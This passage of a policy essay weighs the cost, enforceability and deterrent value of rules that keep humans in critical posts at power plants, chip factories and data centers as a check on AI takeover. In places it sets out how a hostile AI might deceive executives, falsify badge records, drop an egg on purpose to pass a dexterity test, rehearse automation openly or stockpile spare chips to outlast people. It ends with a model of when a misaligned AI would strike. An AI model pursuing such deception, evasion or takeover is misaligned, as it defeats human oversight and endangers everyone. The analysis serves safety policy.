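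Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so they would pay to train AI on the scarce skills. Where that training wasn't enough, she expects AI to rely on trial and error. Lee agrees that companies will try to automate the most valuable physical tasks.

ASML's experience with the PAS 5500, one of its oldest machines, supports both of them. ASML introduced it in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still in use. About ten years ago the company started a program to keep them running until at least 2035, partly because it was losing expertise as experienced engineers retired. Its engineers have had to recover old documents and reverse-engineer components. If the manufacturer has this much trouble with its own machine, it doesn't seem absurd to estimate that outsiders would need decades to restart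 an entire industry. But the program shows that people can recover lost knowledge when they have working machines to study, and a capable AI might do it faster.

Trial and error in a chip factory would still take time, however quickly an AI could think. If a mistake shows up only in the finished chip, each attempt takes up to six months, so ten attempts in a row could take five years. But many mistakes show up earlier. One of ASML's newest inspection machines can reveal defects up to a month and a half before the final electrical tests, and a fault in the light source would be obvious much sooner. An AI could also test several ideas at once on different wafers. The long wait would therefore protect the human role mainly where problems are subtle and each fix depends on the result of the last one.

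ASML is investing in the sort of training that Cotra describes. It put €1.3 billion into the French AI company Mistral in 2025 and is adopting tools trained on ASML's source code and documentation. These are written sources, so the tools don't yet show whether an AI can acquire knowledge that engineers never wrote down.

AI will probably learn to diagnose faults before robots can do all the repairs. During that period, a factory might manage with workers who wear head cameras and follow an AI's instructions, the arrangement that Lee and Cotra discuss. Almost anyone with cleanroom training could do this work, so a refusal by ASML's 10,000 experts would have much less effect.

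### Why this is a weak safeguard

Field engineers can refuse to work, but they have no authority over what a factory makes. An expert in wafer positioning has no particular reason to know whether the chips will go into phones or a dangerous AI's data center. Their job is to get machines running again quickly, and nobody trains them to look for signs of AI misuse. The decision to withdraw them would probably come from ASML's management or a government that had learned of the danger some other way.

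Governments can be slow. Congress has spent eight months on the MATCH Act without finishing it, and the original version gave allies another 150 days to respond. ASML could recall its engineers in a day, but it would give up some of its most dependable income. China accounted for 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees issued this year, a foreign company can also face severe penalties if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML might therefore be unable to comply with both Chinese law and foreign sanctions.

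Centralized control lets managers who make the right decision withdraw thousands of field engineers without persuading each one. But it also means a hostile AI has fewer people to deceive. The AI might convince a few executives that a real warning was false, or invent a warning that led them to cut off a competitor's factory.

Even withdrawing all the engineers would stop only the production of new chips, and that would take a while. If a factory's output fell steadily to zero over the 18 months after they left, it would still produce as many chips as it normally makes in nine months. If AI companies had been adding as much computing power each year as they already owned, their total would grow by another 75 percent before the supply ended, ignoring chips that wore out.

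If ASML's engineers stopped work, the chips already in data centers would keep working until they failed. The engineers could therefore limit an AI's growth over several years, and the AI would have to learn to do without them to keep expanding indefinitely. But they could do almost nothing about an AI already causing harm, and a technician who can cut the power to one data center could do more in the first hour than all of them together.

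## The cost of forgoing automation in power, chips and data centers

A rule that kept people in a few critical posts would add little to the cost of running AI, but a rule that reserved every physical job for them could prevent most of the growth AI might bring. For any such rule:

yearly cost = J × (w − m) + s × V + G

J is the number of jobs the rule preserves, w is the yearly cost of employing a person in one of them, and m is the cost of a machine that could do the same work. V is the value of what existing plants could produce, and s is the share of it lost because people work more slowly than machines or need room and safe conditions. G is the profit that companies forgo because they can't build or run new plants faster than they can hire people for them.

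Keeping people in most of these jobs adds no cost today, because no machine can do them. The rule adds a cost only when a machine could do the job for less than the worker's wage, and that cost is the difference between the two. The estimates below count the whole wage, as if the machine were free, so they overstate the cost.

### Wages in each layer

US nuclear plants spent nearly $10.5 billion on labor in 2023, according to NEI's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025). The report's figures for capital spending, $5.44 billion in total and $7.06 per megawatt-hour, imply that the plants generated about 770 million megawatt-hours. Labor therefore cost about $13.60 per megawatt-hour, or 43 percent of the total cost of $31.76. The true share is lower, because NEI's total leaves out interest, depreciation, property taxes and the storage of spent fuel. NEI is a trade association, but NLR, a US national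 laboratory, uses its figures to estimate the cost of running large reactors.

The Nuclear Energy Institute counts 70,000 jobs at nuclear plants, or about 740 per gigawatt, at an average of $150,000 each. Few of these people work in control rooms, and many work in maintenance, engineering and security. US law requires a four-person crew for a single running reactor, and staffing it around the clock takes about 17 full-time jobs. At $150,000 each, these jobs cost about 31 cents per megawatt-hour for a one-gigawatt reactor, or 1 percent of the total cost. The industry cut its operating costs by a third between 2012 and 2023, and the crew rule was in force throughout.

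Gas plants need far fewer people. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building a data center for OpenAI's Stargate project with its own gas turbines, which Cleanview estimates could supply about 1.2 gigawatts. Crusoe expected more than 100 permanent jobs there, including turbine operators, data center technicians and maintenance staff, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). If a gas plant employed 50 people per gigawatt at $150,000 each, labor would cost less than a dollar per megawatt-hour.

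Labor is also a small part of the cost of making chips. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) puts it at under 2 percent of the cost of a finished wafer, and equipment at well over two-thirds. Labor costs in the United States and Taiwan differ by roughly 200 percent, yet TSMC pays less than 10 percent more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan. The 2 percent figure probably excludes the wages of equipment makers' field engineers, which factories pay through service contracts and machine prices.

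Estimates of permanent jobs at the Abilene data center vary widely. In their agreement with the city, the developers guaranteed only 57, at an average wage of $57,600, according to Gizmodo, but that is a minimum and a poor guide to how many people the site needs. Texas Standard reported about 300, roughly as many as a large Walmart employs. Oracle (2025), which leases the site, expected nearly 1,700, including jobs at a nearby expansion. Even the highest count is small for such an expensive site.

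### A one-gigawatt example

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) estimates that another Stargate site near Abilene will cost $53 billion for 1,400 megawatts, or about $37.9 billion per gigawatt. Suppose that a one-gigawatt data center costs this much, its equipment and buildings last five years on average, and it runs at full power all year. Suppose also that electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, and that the site employs 1,700 people at the nuclear industry's average labor cost. Without interest, the yearly cost is:

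| Item | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, buildings and other capital | $7,571 million | 91.6% |
| Electricity | $438 million | 5.3% |
| Data center staff | $255 million | 3.1% |
| Total | $8,264 million | 100% |

If the electricity came from nuclear plants, about $119 million of its price would pay for the plants' staff. Keeping everyone at the data center and the power plants would then cost $374 million a year, or 4.5 percent of the total. Keeping 300 people at the data center and 50 at a gas plant would cost less than 1 percent of the total.

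Chip factory wages would add at most $30 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the total, if wafers made up a fifth of the data center's capital cost.

A safeguard wouldn't need all these people. Suppose a law required ten posts to have someone on duty around the clock: four at the reactor's controls, two at the substation and four in the data center's electrical rooms. Each post would need five employees to cover nights, vacations and training, so the law would require 50 jobs, costing $7.5 million a year, or 0.09 percent of the total.

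### What technicians do by hand

Data center technicians replace failed parts such as drives and power supplies, clean and reconnect fiber-optic cables, look for coolant leaks and install new racks. This work still has to happen on site. DatacenterDynamics reported that Oracle required applicants for its Abilene jobs to be willing to live within 50 miles.

Many tasks that don't require physical work no longer need anyone on site. Staff can restart a server or reinstall its software from another city. Drones and robots now do some inspection rounds in the energy industry. Siemens Energy uses them to examine power lines and industrial plants with cameras, thermal imaging and laser scanners, according to the trade magazine POWER.

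Repair is harder to automate than inspection. In Cotra and Lee, Lee points out that a robot has to apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it, which the human hand's many touch sensors help it do. Others expect robots to make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors. Lee also suggests redesigning machines with bigger knobs so that cheap robots with clumsy hands could use them. A data center could similarly buy servers that slide out whole, without small connectors to unplug. That would make technicians easier to replace long before robots had hands as good as theirs.

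### Output lost to slower work

Output losses can easily exceed wages because the equipment is expensive. The example data center costs about $940,000 an hour whether or not it is working. If a rule reduced its output by 3.1 percent, the loss would equal its entire payroll. A chip factory that loses 2 percent of its output while machines wait for repairs also loses the equivalent of its entire payroll.

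But slow repairs need not cause losses this large. Meta's training job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Suppose each interruption disables one server, and repairs take ten hours longer with a technician than with a robot. The extra delay would keep about 0.1 percent of the servers out of use on average, which would cost $8 million a year. The loss would be much larger if one failed server stopped thousands of others working on the same job and no spare was ready.

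Technicians also need aisles wide enough and air cool enough to work in safely and comfortably. A data hall built only for machines might pack its racks more tightly or run hotter. Staff who only operate the breakers constrain the hall's design less, because they can work in a separate electrical room.

### Yggdrasil: running oil platforms from shore

Getting workers to a site is especially expensive at sea. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, is developing the Yggdrasil oil and gas field more than 150 kilometers off Norway's coast. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that Aker BP plans to start production in 2027 and run all three platforms from a control room in Stavanger. Two platforms will normally have nobody on board, and Aker BP hopes to leave the third, the central platform, empty for periods.

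Koch explains that pumps, compressors and underwater equipment have to start and stop in a precise order while the pressure in the wells keeps changing. After a mistake, the company can lose a week's production or have to fly technicians out by helicopter. Aker BP wants operators to eventually start the whole field with one button. Siemens Energy and Aker BP are also developing AI that warns of unusual readings, ranks the jobs that need doing and drafts shift plans.

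Koch's company supplies the project's control and telecommunications systems, so he has a commercial interest in its success. His article includes no staffing or cost figures, and the field hasn't yet operated this way. The article is good evidence of a major oil company's plans, but weak evidence that remote operation is reliable or saves money.

Yggdrasil would keep humans in charge but remove most of the people who could work on the equipment directly. Koch writes that operators should have the final say over industrial AI. But the operators in Stavanger would depend on a communications link to monitor the platform and send commands. If hostile software took over that link, someone might have to fly to the platform to operate a valve by hand.

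Companies have less reason to remove operators from a power plant on land than from an offshore site, because the operators can drive to work. But companies that automate dangerous or remote sites may develop equipment cheap enough to use everywhere else.

### How much growth a rule could prevent

Estimates of forgone growth vary far more than estimates of wages. Construction is a likely source of forgone growth because builders greatly outnumber permanent staff. Oracle reported more than 6,400 construction workers a day at Abilene, nearly four times its estimate of permanent jobs. If a shortage of builders delayed the one-gigawatt data center by a month after its owner had bought the equipment, the owner would lose about $630 million of the equipment's five-year life, more than two years' pay for everyone who would work there.

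*The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, presents a detailed case for very fast growth. Forethought expects AI to master office work before physical work. For a while, AI would direct human workers through cameras and earpieces. Forethought estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would increase physical output about tenfold.

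A rule requiring people to do the manual work would still allow the tenfold increase, because people would be doing that work at this stage anyway. The rule would prevent the next stage Forethought expects, in which robots build the factories that build more robots.

The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Forethought estimates that it could double in about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. One of its two calculations starts with US manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as its factories and equipment. At that rate, the factories could reproduce themselves in two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

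The other calculation is for a $100,000 robot that works day and night and earns $240,000 a year. It would pay for its own construction in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because companies would also have to build new factories, then shortens it to about one year because AI would replace human engineers and managers. Neither calculation is precise, and Forethought says later in the same article that the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

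Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. It suggests that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These comparisons indicate what might be physically possible, but they are poor evidence of what would happen, because animals don't need chip factories to reproduce.

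Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year. Today's economy can't do this because it wouldn't have enough workers to staff the extra factories. If companies could manufacture workers, they could reinvest far more of what they produce.

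*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online post that uses the same kind of data, shows how the estimate changes as the assumptions become more realistic. These figures are for factories that run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Free labor, all output reinvested | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years |
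| Plus costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.0 years |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 years |
| Plus spending on ordinary consumption | 2.2 years |

These calculations all assume that machines can already do every necessary job. The post acknowledges that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Growth would also start slowly, leaving time to train many reactor operators. Even if AI could do all human cognitive work today, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and two more to double again.

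By TechInsights' figure, replacing workers would save TSMC less than 2 percent of its costs, which gives some support to Lee's doubt that people are what limits chip output. But workers may be hard to find even when their pay is a small share of costs, and a factory without a qualified night shift can't run at night, however little the shift would cost. Collier points out that a lack of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss making more chips at home.

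Lee is skeptical about robots partly because of what happened with Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. They worked well when he saw them six years before the interview, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. They still aren't, perhaps because of repair costs and thin profits. He thinks that after someone builds a good humanoid prototype, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair.

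That forecast is closer to Forethought's than it looks. According to Forethought, manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. Getting from 100,000 to 100 million takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. The larger disagreements are about when suitable robots will exist, whether they will last long enough to be worth building, and how much their production will accelerate.

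*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labor broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The review leaves open how strictly governments will regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks will slow production. Better data would help, but *Explosive growth from substitution* notes that nobody has seriously studied labor's share of the cost of today's AI supply chain.

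The economists Jones and Tonetti provide some evidence about the cost of a general freeze on automation. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Improving machines helps less when people still have to do all the work in between.

A narrow rule would have a much smaller effect. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that task. By the same reasoning, a rule that reserved one task in 1,000 for people wouldn't limit production until it had grown a thousandfold. This assumes that the freed workers have the right skills and live in the right places, so a government would have to start training them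 well before it needed them.

### Is solving alignment cheaper?

One reader of Understanding AI argued that Lee's principle would cost more than aligning AI, because it would sacrifice a great deal of productivity, while an aligned AI could work safely in the physical world. The reader admitted that alignment might fail and was willing to consider Lee's approach if it did.

The objection is convincing against a general ban on capable robots, but much less so against the ten posts in the one-gigawatt example, which would add less than 0.1% to the yearly cost. The proposal to let one on-site operator run up to ten robots falls in between. If each robot did one person's work, output could grow about tenfold before operators ran short, and the rule would then start to cost as much as a ban.

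By a rough calculation, a ban on robots would have to reduce the risk of a takeover by over 2,000 times as much as filling the critical posts would to justify its cost. Suppose a takeover would destroy $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Filling the critical posts for 100 gigawatts of data centers would cost $750 million a year, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of a takeover by at least one in 133,000. If a ban on robots cost 2 percent of world output, or $2 trillion a year, it would have to reduce that chance by at least two percentage points. Counting the lives at stake would lower both thresholds but leave the ratio between them unchanged.

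People can estimate the cost of keeping workers in critical posts, but nobody knows what it would cost to solve alignment, or whether more money would be enough. Governments could pay for those posts while researchers work on alignment, and drop the staffing requirement if the research succeeds.

Forgoing some of this growth might even be a benefit. Forethought warns that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover require new physical infrastructure under AI control. A limit on robot factories would slow the construction of hospitals and homes, but also of the infrastructure a hostile AI would need to operate without people.

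## Whether firms and states would keep to such rules

Even a rule that costs little achieves little if companies evade it or a government drops it to keep up with a rival. In the United States, one arrangement on the railroads and another in the ports have kept workers in place after their employers wanted fewer of them. Both have lasted so far, though not under the pressure of a race between countries.

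### Two-person train crews

American freight trains had about five crew members in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives the train, and the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some railroads have since begun running trains with one person. Regulators took more interest after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people.

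The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railroad safety regulator, took more than ten years to bring in a rule requiring train crews of at least two people. It proposed the rule in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2019. A court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, and the FRA issued a final rule in April 2024. Rail unions wanted the rule, and only 64 of about 13,441 individual comments opposed it, but the FRA's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) estimates that more than half of these comments used a form letter. AAR (2024), the railroads' trade association, said the rule had "no proven connection to rail safety".

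The FRA put the cost at $6.6 million over ten years, or about $0.9 million a year, which would pay only nine people $100,000 each. The estimate is low because it covers safety devices, paperwork and administration but leaves out the second crew member's wages. The FRA reasoned that railroads could avoid those wages by getting permission to use one person. An estimate for the 2016 proposal included labor and went as high as $27.7 million. The dissenting judge in the Eleventh Circuit thought it absurd to require more labor and ignore its cost. Her objection seems right, because the FRA told the court that it expected two people to remain the norm. The agency had too little data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

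eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) contains extensive exemptions from its two-person crew requirement. Small and regional railroads could keep one-person operations that were already at least two years old. They can start new ones by notifying the FRA, if the trains don't carry the most dangerous cargoes. The rule also exempts remote-controlled trains, some tourist trains, and trains loading at mines at 10 miles per hour or less. A large railroad must apply for special approval and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The FRA takes public comments and normally decides within 120 days.

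This standard has the same weakness as the rules on nuclear crews, since better technology makes an exemption easier to justify. Locomotives in most one-person freight operations must already have an alerter, which does part of the second person's job by stopping the train if the engineer stops responding.

A railroad with special approval must report every year on accidents, injuries, broken rules and each time a dispatcher unexpectedly lost contact with the crew. The FRA can reopen its decision if the report suggests that the operation has become less safe. Most of this information comes from the railroad, but it is easy to check whether a train has a crew of two, and an engineer illegally sent out alone has good reason to complain.

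On August 11, 2026, the appeals court upheld the rule by two votes to one. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reported that the industry groups were considering their options. As of December 2026, the rule still appears to be in force. The FRA kept defending it under President Trump, whose first administration had withdrawn the earlier proposal. BLET, the engineers' union, now wants permanent protection, because a future administration could repeal the rule.

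The ruling might help anyone defending a similar rule for AI, because nobody has statistics on AI takeovers. The railroads objected that the FRA had no statistics showing that two people were safer than one. The majority replied that major accidents are rare and that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". But Congress had given the government power over "every area of railroad safety", and a regulator would need a similarly broad law to require people in data centers.

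Opponents of the rule also argued that its cost would move freight from trains to trucks, which may be less safe. The Federal Railroad Administration didn't expect this, according to its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*. The worry is more serious for AI, because a customer can send computing work to a data center in another country much more easily than a mine can send its coal by road.

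### The dockworkers' contract

A labor contract limits automation in East Coast and Gulf Coast ports. The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union, went on strike for three days in October 2024, and its members ratified the contract in February 2025. The six-year contract runs through September 2030. The union wanted to protect jobs, and the port employers wanted more freedom to modernize. Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union.

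The contract continues an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that runs without people. Employers may still bring in partly automated machines if they protect jobs, reportedly by adding a worker for each new such crane. There seems to be no official estimate of the cost. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Port Infrastructure* (2024) that the effects of automation varied from port to port. If automation often saves little, accepting the ban may not have cost employers much.

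Dockworkers can check compliance themselves because they work beside the equipment every day. In June 2024 their union broke off contract talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks at its gate without union labor. A government inspector might have taken much longer to notice.

A union can also agree to give up such limits. West Coast dockworkers did so in 1960, when they accepted mechanization in return for better pensions and guaranteed pay. That may have been a good deal for them, but if people's jobs are meant to protect everyone from AI, the workers shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether to give up that protection.

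### When each side automates

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in critical posts or automate them. They could be companies or countries. Each starts with a payoff of 10. Automating gains a side 4 and costs its rival 3 in lost business or influence. It also increases the risk of an AI takeover, which costs each of them 2. The numbers are only illustrative:

| | B keeps people | B automates |
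|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 12 |
| **A automates** | A gets 12, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

A does better by automating whether B keeps people (12 instead of 10) or automates (7 instead of 5). The same is true for B, so both automate and end up with 7, although both would have had 10 if they had kept people. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

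Within one country, a government can change the result with inspections and fines. Automating is worth 2 more to a company than keeping people, so the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed 2. A fine above 4 is enough if inspectors catch half of all violations, but if they catch a tenth, it has to be above 20, which a company might not be able to pay.

Nobody can fine the United States or China for breaking such rules, but if one cheats by automating, the other can retaliate by automating too. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 10 a year if both comply, 12 a year while it cheats undetected, and 7 a year once its rival finds out. If it values a payoff 10 percent less for each year it has to wait, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for about nine years or more. This suggests that the threat of retaliation could deter cheating, but the calculation assumes that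 a head start doesn't grow. If robots build more robots, a country that cheats for two years may be so far ahead that retaliation no longer matters.

Fear of a takeover can also change the choice. If each side thinks the added risk from its own automation lowers its payoff by 5 instead of 2, automating alone brings it only 9, less than the 10 it gets when both keep people. If both automate, each gets 1, less than the 2 it would get by keeping people while its rival automated. Both sides then keep people even without a penalty. They don't have to trust each other, but both have to believe the danger is that large, and experts disagree widely about how large it is.

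Now suppose that one automated country is enough to create the whole danger, and that a second adds nothing to it. Each side then loses 5 if anybody automates:

| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 9 |
| **A automates** | A gets 9, B gets 2 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Each side now wants to do whatever the other does. This may be the more realistic case, because a single self-sufficient AI could threaten everyone. A should keep people only if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will. An expected penalty of 1 for automating would lower that threshold to 60 percent. Inspections would be valuable even if they never led to a punishment, since they could reassure each side that the other was keeping to the agreement.

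### Checking robots and counting people

How often inspectors catch violations depends on what they have to look for. In the comments on Lee's essay in Understanding AI, the reader who wanted to ban dexterous robots argued that any rule would need to work worldwide. The reader expected some countries to refuse to agree and the profits from cheating to be large, so the majority would need a way to spot violations by the rest. This need for detection was the reader's main objection to allowing repair robots that take commands only from an operator on site.

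A hidden network link is hard to find because a radio chip is tiny and the robot's owner can switch it off during an inspection. An inspector could put the robot in a room that blocks radio signals, but this would show only that the robot can work without a link, not that it never uses one. Dexterity is easier to check because inspectors can count a hand's joints, look for touch sensors and measure how precisely the fingers move.

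Inspectors shouldn't rely on asking a robot to pick up an egg to test its dexterity, because its software could make it drop the egg on purpose. But a robot's fingers are harder to hide than its radio. Inspectors could also check the few factories that make the high-precision gearboxes for robot joints.

Suppose a site has 1,000 robots, ten of which break the rules, and inspectors examine 100 at random. If they recognize an illegal hand 90 percent of the time, they have about a 61 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If they recognize a hidden link only 20 percent of the time, the chance is about 18 percent. With the payoffs in the first table, a fine would have to exceed about 3.3 to deter illegal hands and about 11 to deter hidden links.

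Counting staff is easier still, at least at a reactor. The required crew is small and licensed, and the NRC has resident inspectors at operating plants who can walk into the control room at any hour and check who is there.

Compliance is harder to check at a large data center. The people working there come from several companies, many are contractors, and none needs a federal license to be there. Even the number of permanent jobs at the Abilene site is unclear. A rule that required ten named posts, with someone in each at all times, would be much easier to check than one that required "enough" technicians, which would lead to disputes over who counted.

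Random visits would work fairly well for such a rule. If a company left a post empty on one shift in five, an inspector who made ten surprise visits a year would have an 89 percent chance of finding it empty at least once. If it were one shift in 20, the chance would be 40 percent. Badge records could cover the shifts between visits, but the company's software keeps those records, and a hostile AI could change them.

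Inspectors would also have to check that the people in these posts could operate the equipment themselves, because a company could meet a staffing requirement with a guard who has never touched a breaker. Inspectors should ask whoever is on duty to disconnect a spare circuit without help from the site's software, and time how long it takes.

These checks are harder between countries. Satellite images can show a large data center but not who is in its electrical room. China and the United States would have to let each other's inspectors into sites that both consider important to national security. The visits might be a little more acceptable if the inspectors stayed in the electrical rooms, away from the servers.

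### Commitments under pressure in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning in the first table, that a company that stops while its rivals continue loses ground, and the risk from their systems remains.

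Governments feel the same pressure. *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a January 2026 memorandum by Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. He told the military to adopt AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes this would probably not keep a human in a critical post to guard against a takeover when an AI could do the job faster.

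The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the EU postponed the duties most relevant here, including human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on July 27 delayed them by 16 to 24 months. The delay can't be explained by competition alone, because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Still, a company that had hired and trained people to meet the original date would have spent money that its competitors saved.

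In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors could still be useful if the companies let them check who can cut the power to a data center.

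Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither arrangement limits automation or lets one country inspect the other. In the first payoff table, talking would change nothing, because each side would still gain by automating. In the second, talking could help a lot if it convinced each government that the other feared the same thing.

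### Naming AI a critical sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include model developers, data centers, chip factories and the services that deliver AI to customers. It would also include electricity equipment integral to a data center, such as an on-site power plant.

A lead agency would coordinate with the industry and identify the companies whose failure would do the most harm. AI companies would have to report incidents under a 2022 law. Separately, Congress would tell CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers. The task force would then work with companies on enforceable standards.

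The proposal contains no minimum staffing rule. It is mainly about foreign attackers who might steal a model, corrupt its training data or cut its electricity. Some of its measures could speed up automation, since the lead agency could help companies get permits and financing to build faster.

Regulators currently have no full list of the sites that a staffing rule would cover, and no agency whose job is to visit them. They could build on security audits of data centers. With a small addition to the audit, a team that was already checking a data center's guards and locks could also check whether someone in the electrical room could disconnect the servers by hand.

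Designating data centers as a critical infrastructure sector would not by itself require firms to keep people in them. The United States already designates nuclear reactors this way, but a reactor needs four people on shift because the NRC requires it under its own legal powers, and the NRC can shut down a plant that doesn't comply. Congress would have to give some agency similar powers over data centers. Even the designation isn't certain, since the president declined in 2024 to make space systems and the bioeconomy separate sectors.

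### Two views of competitive pressure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could gradually reduce human control even if no AI seizes power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, they have less reason to do so. A company that keeps people involved in its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that protects human roles falls behind its rivals.

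Kulveit and colleagues also expect the pressures to reinforce one another. Companies that make money from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits to it. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI has less reason to listen to workers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI's autonomy in some areas, but expect such measures to be hard to sustain without international coordination.

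The railroads and ports support part of this argument. Unions fought for both sets of limits, and their leverage came from the fact that trains and ports couldn't run without their members. If machines could replace everyone at once, a strike would no longer halt operations. The people best placed to defend a rule could therefore lose their leverage just when employers had the most to gain from breaking it. This is a good reason to put the rule into law while workers still have that leverage.

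Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organizations need years or decades to learn how to use a capable AI system after it is invented. They think adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but when hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

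Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think competition always pushes companies to give up control of AI. In their view, a poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes to be good business, so companies have their own reasons to keep people supervising it. They expect this supervision to make up a growing share of human work and want regulation to support it.

Their argument is convincing for reactors and power grids, where a serious accident could ruin the owner and regulators can refuse permission. It also suggests that a staffing rule would meet little resistance in its early years, since most owners would keep people anyway. But owners who are slow to automate may still remove people once the machines have proved reliable. US freight railroads, a safety-critical industry, cut the typical crew from five people to two in about 30 years.

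The argument is weaker for data centers. If a robot damages a server, the company loses some equipment and a little computing time, but nobody dies. The owners are often AI companies or their close partners, who understand the technology and want more computing power quickly. They could test robots on their own servers without a safety regulator's approval. Competition will probably weaken a staffing rule in data centers first, so inspections matter most there.

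## Whether dependence deters a takeover or only delays it

Even if every company and government obeyed such rules, the rules would prevent a takeover only if they changed what a misaligned AI decided to do. They might deter the AI permanently or only delay the takeover.

### Why killing everyone today would be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI might be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replies that the AI would lose too, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts, and GPUs need replacing after about five to seven years.

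A clever AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but it couldn't be sure until it had tried. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Good robots wouldn't remove this risk, because the AI would still need to know how to repair each particular machine.

The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, because otherwise its survival wouldn't matter to it. AI Impacts thinks an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize power. But the group admits that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do something similar.

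AI Impacts expects that people would notice if an AI practiced working without them before a takeover, because making chips or running its own grid is easier to detect than lying about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online post, predicts that people would attack a conventional robot industry before the AI could finish it.

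This is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies want AI to run chip factories, so an AI could practice openly while working for its customers. Outlawing fully automated chip factories would make building one a warning sign again, a benefit of enforced dependence that its supporters rarely mention.

A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it misses obvious partial solutions because it never examines these problems from the viewpoint of an AI trying to solve them. One such solution might be to run much less hardware. An AI that used only 1 percent of the world's AI chips would have 99 spares for each chip in use. With some solar panels and enough robots to swap parts, it might last for decades without making a new chip. But the robots would wear out too, and nobody knows whether they could keep one another working long enough to rebuild an industry.

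### Acting now, waiting or cooperating

Suppose that lasting control of the world is worth 1 to a misaligned AI, and that being shut down or running out of power is worth 0. Its choices are then worth:

act now = A × H

wait = L × Q

cooperate = C
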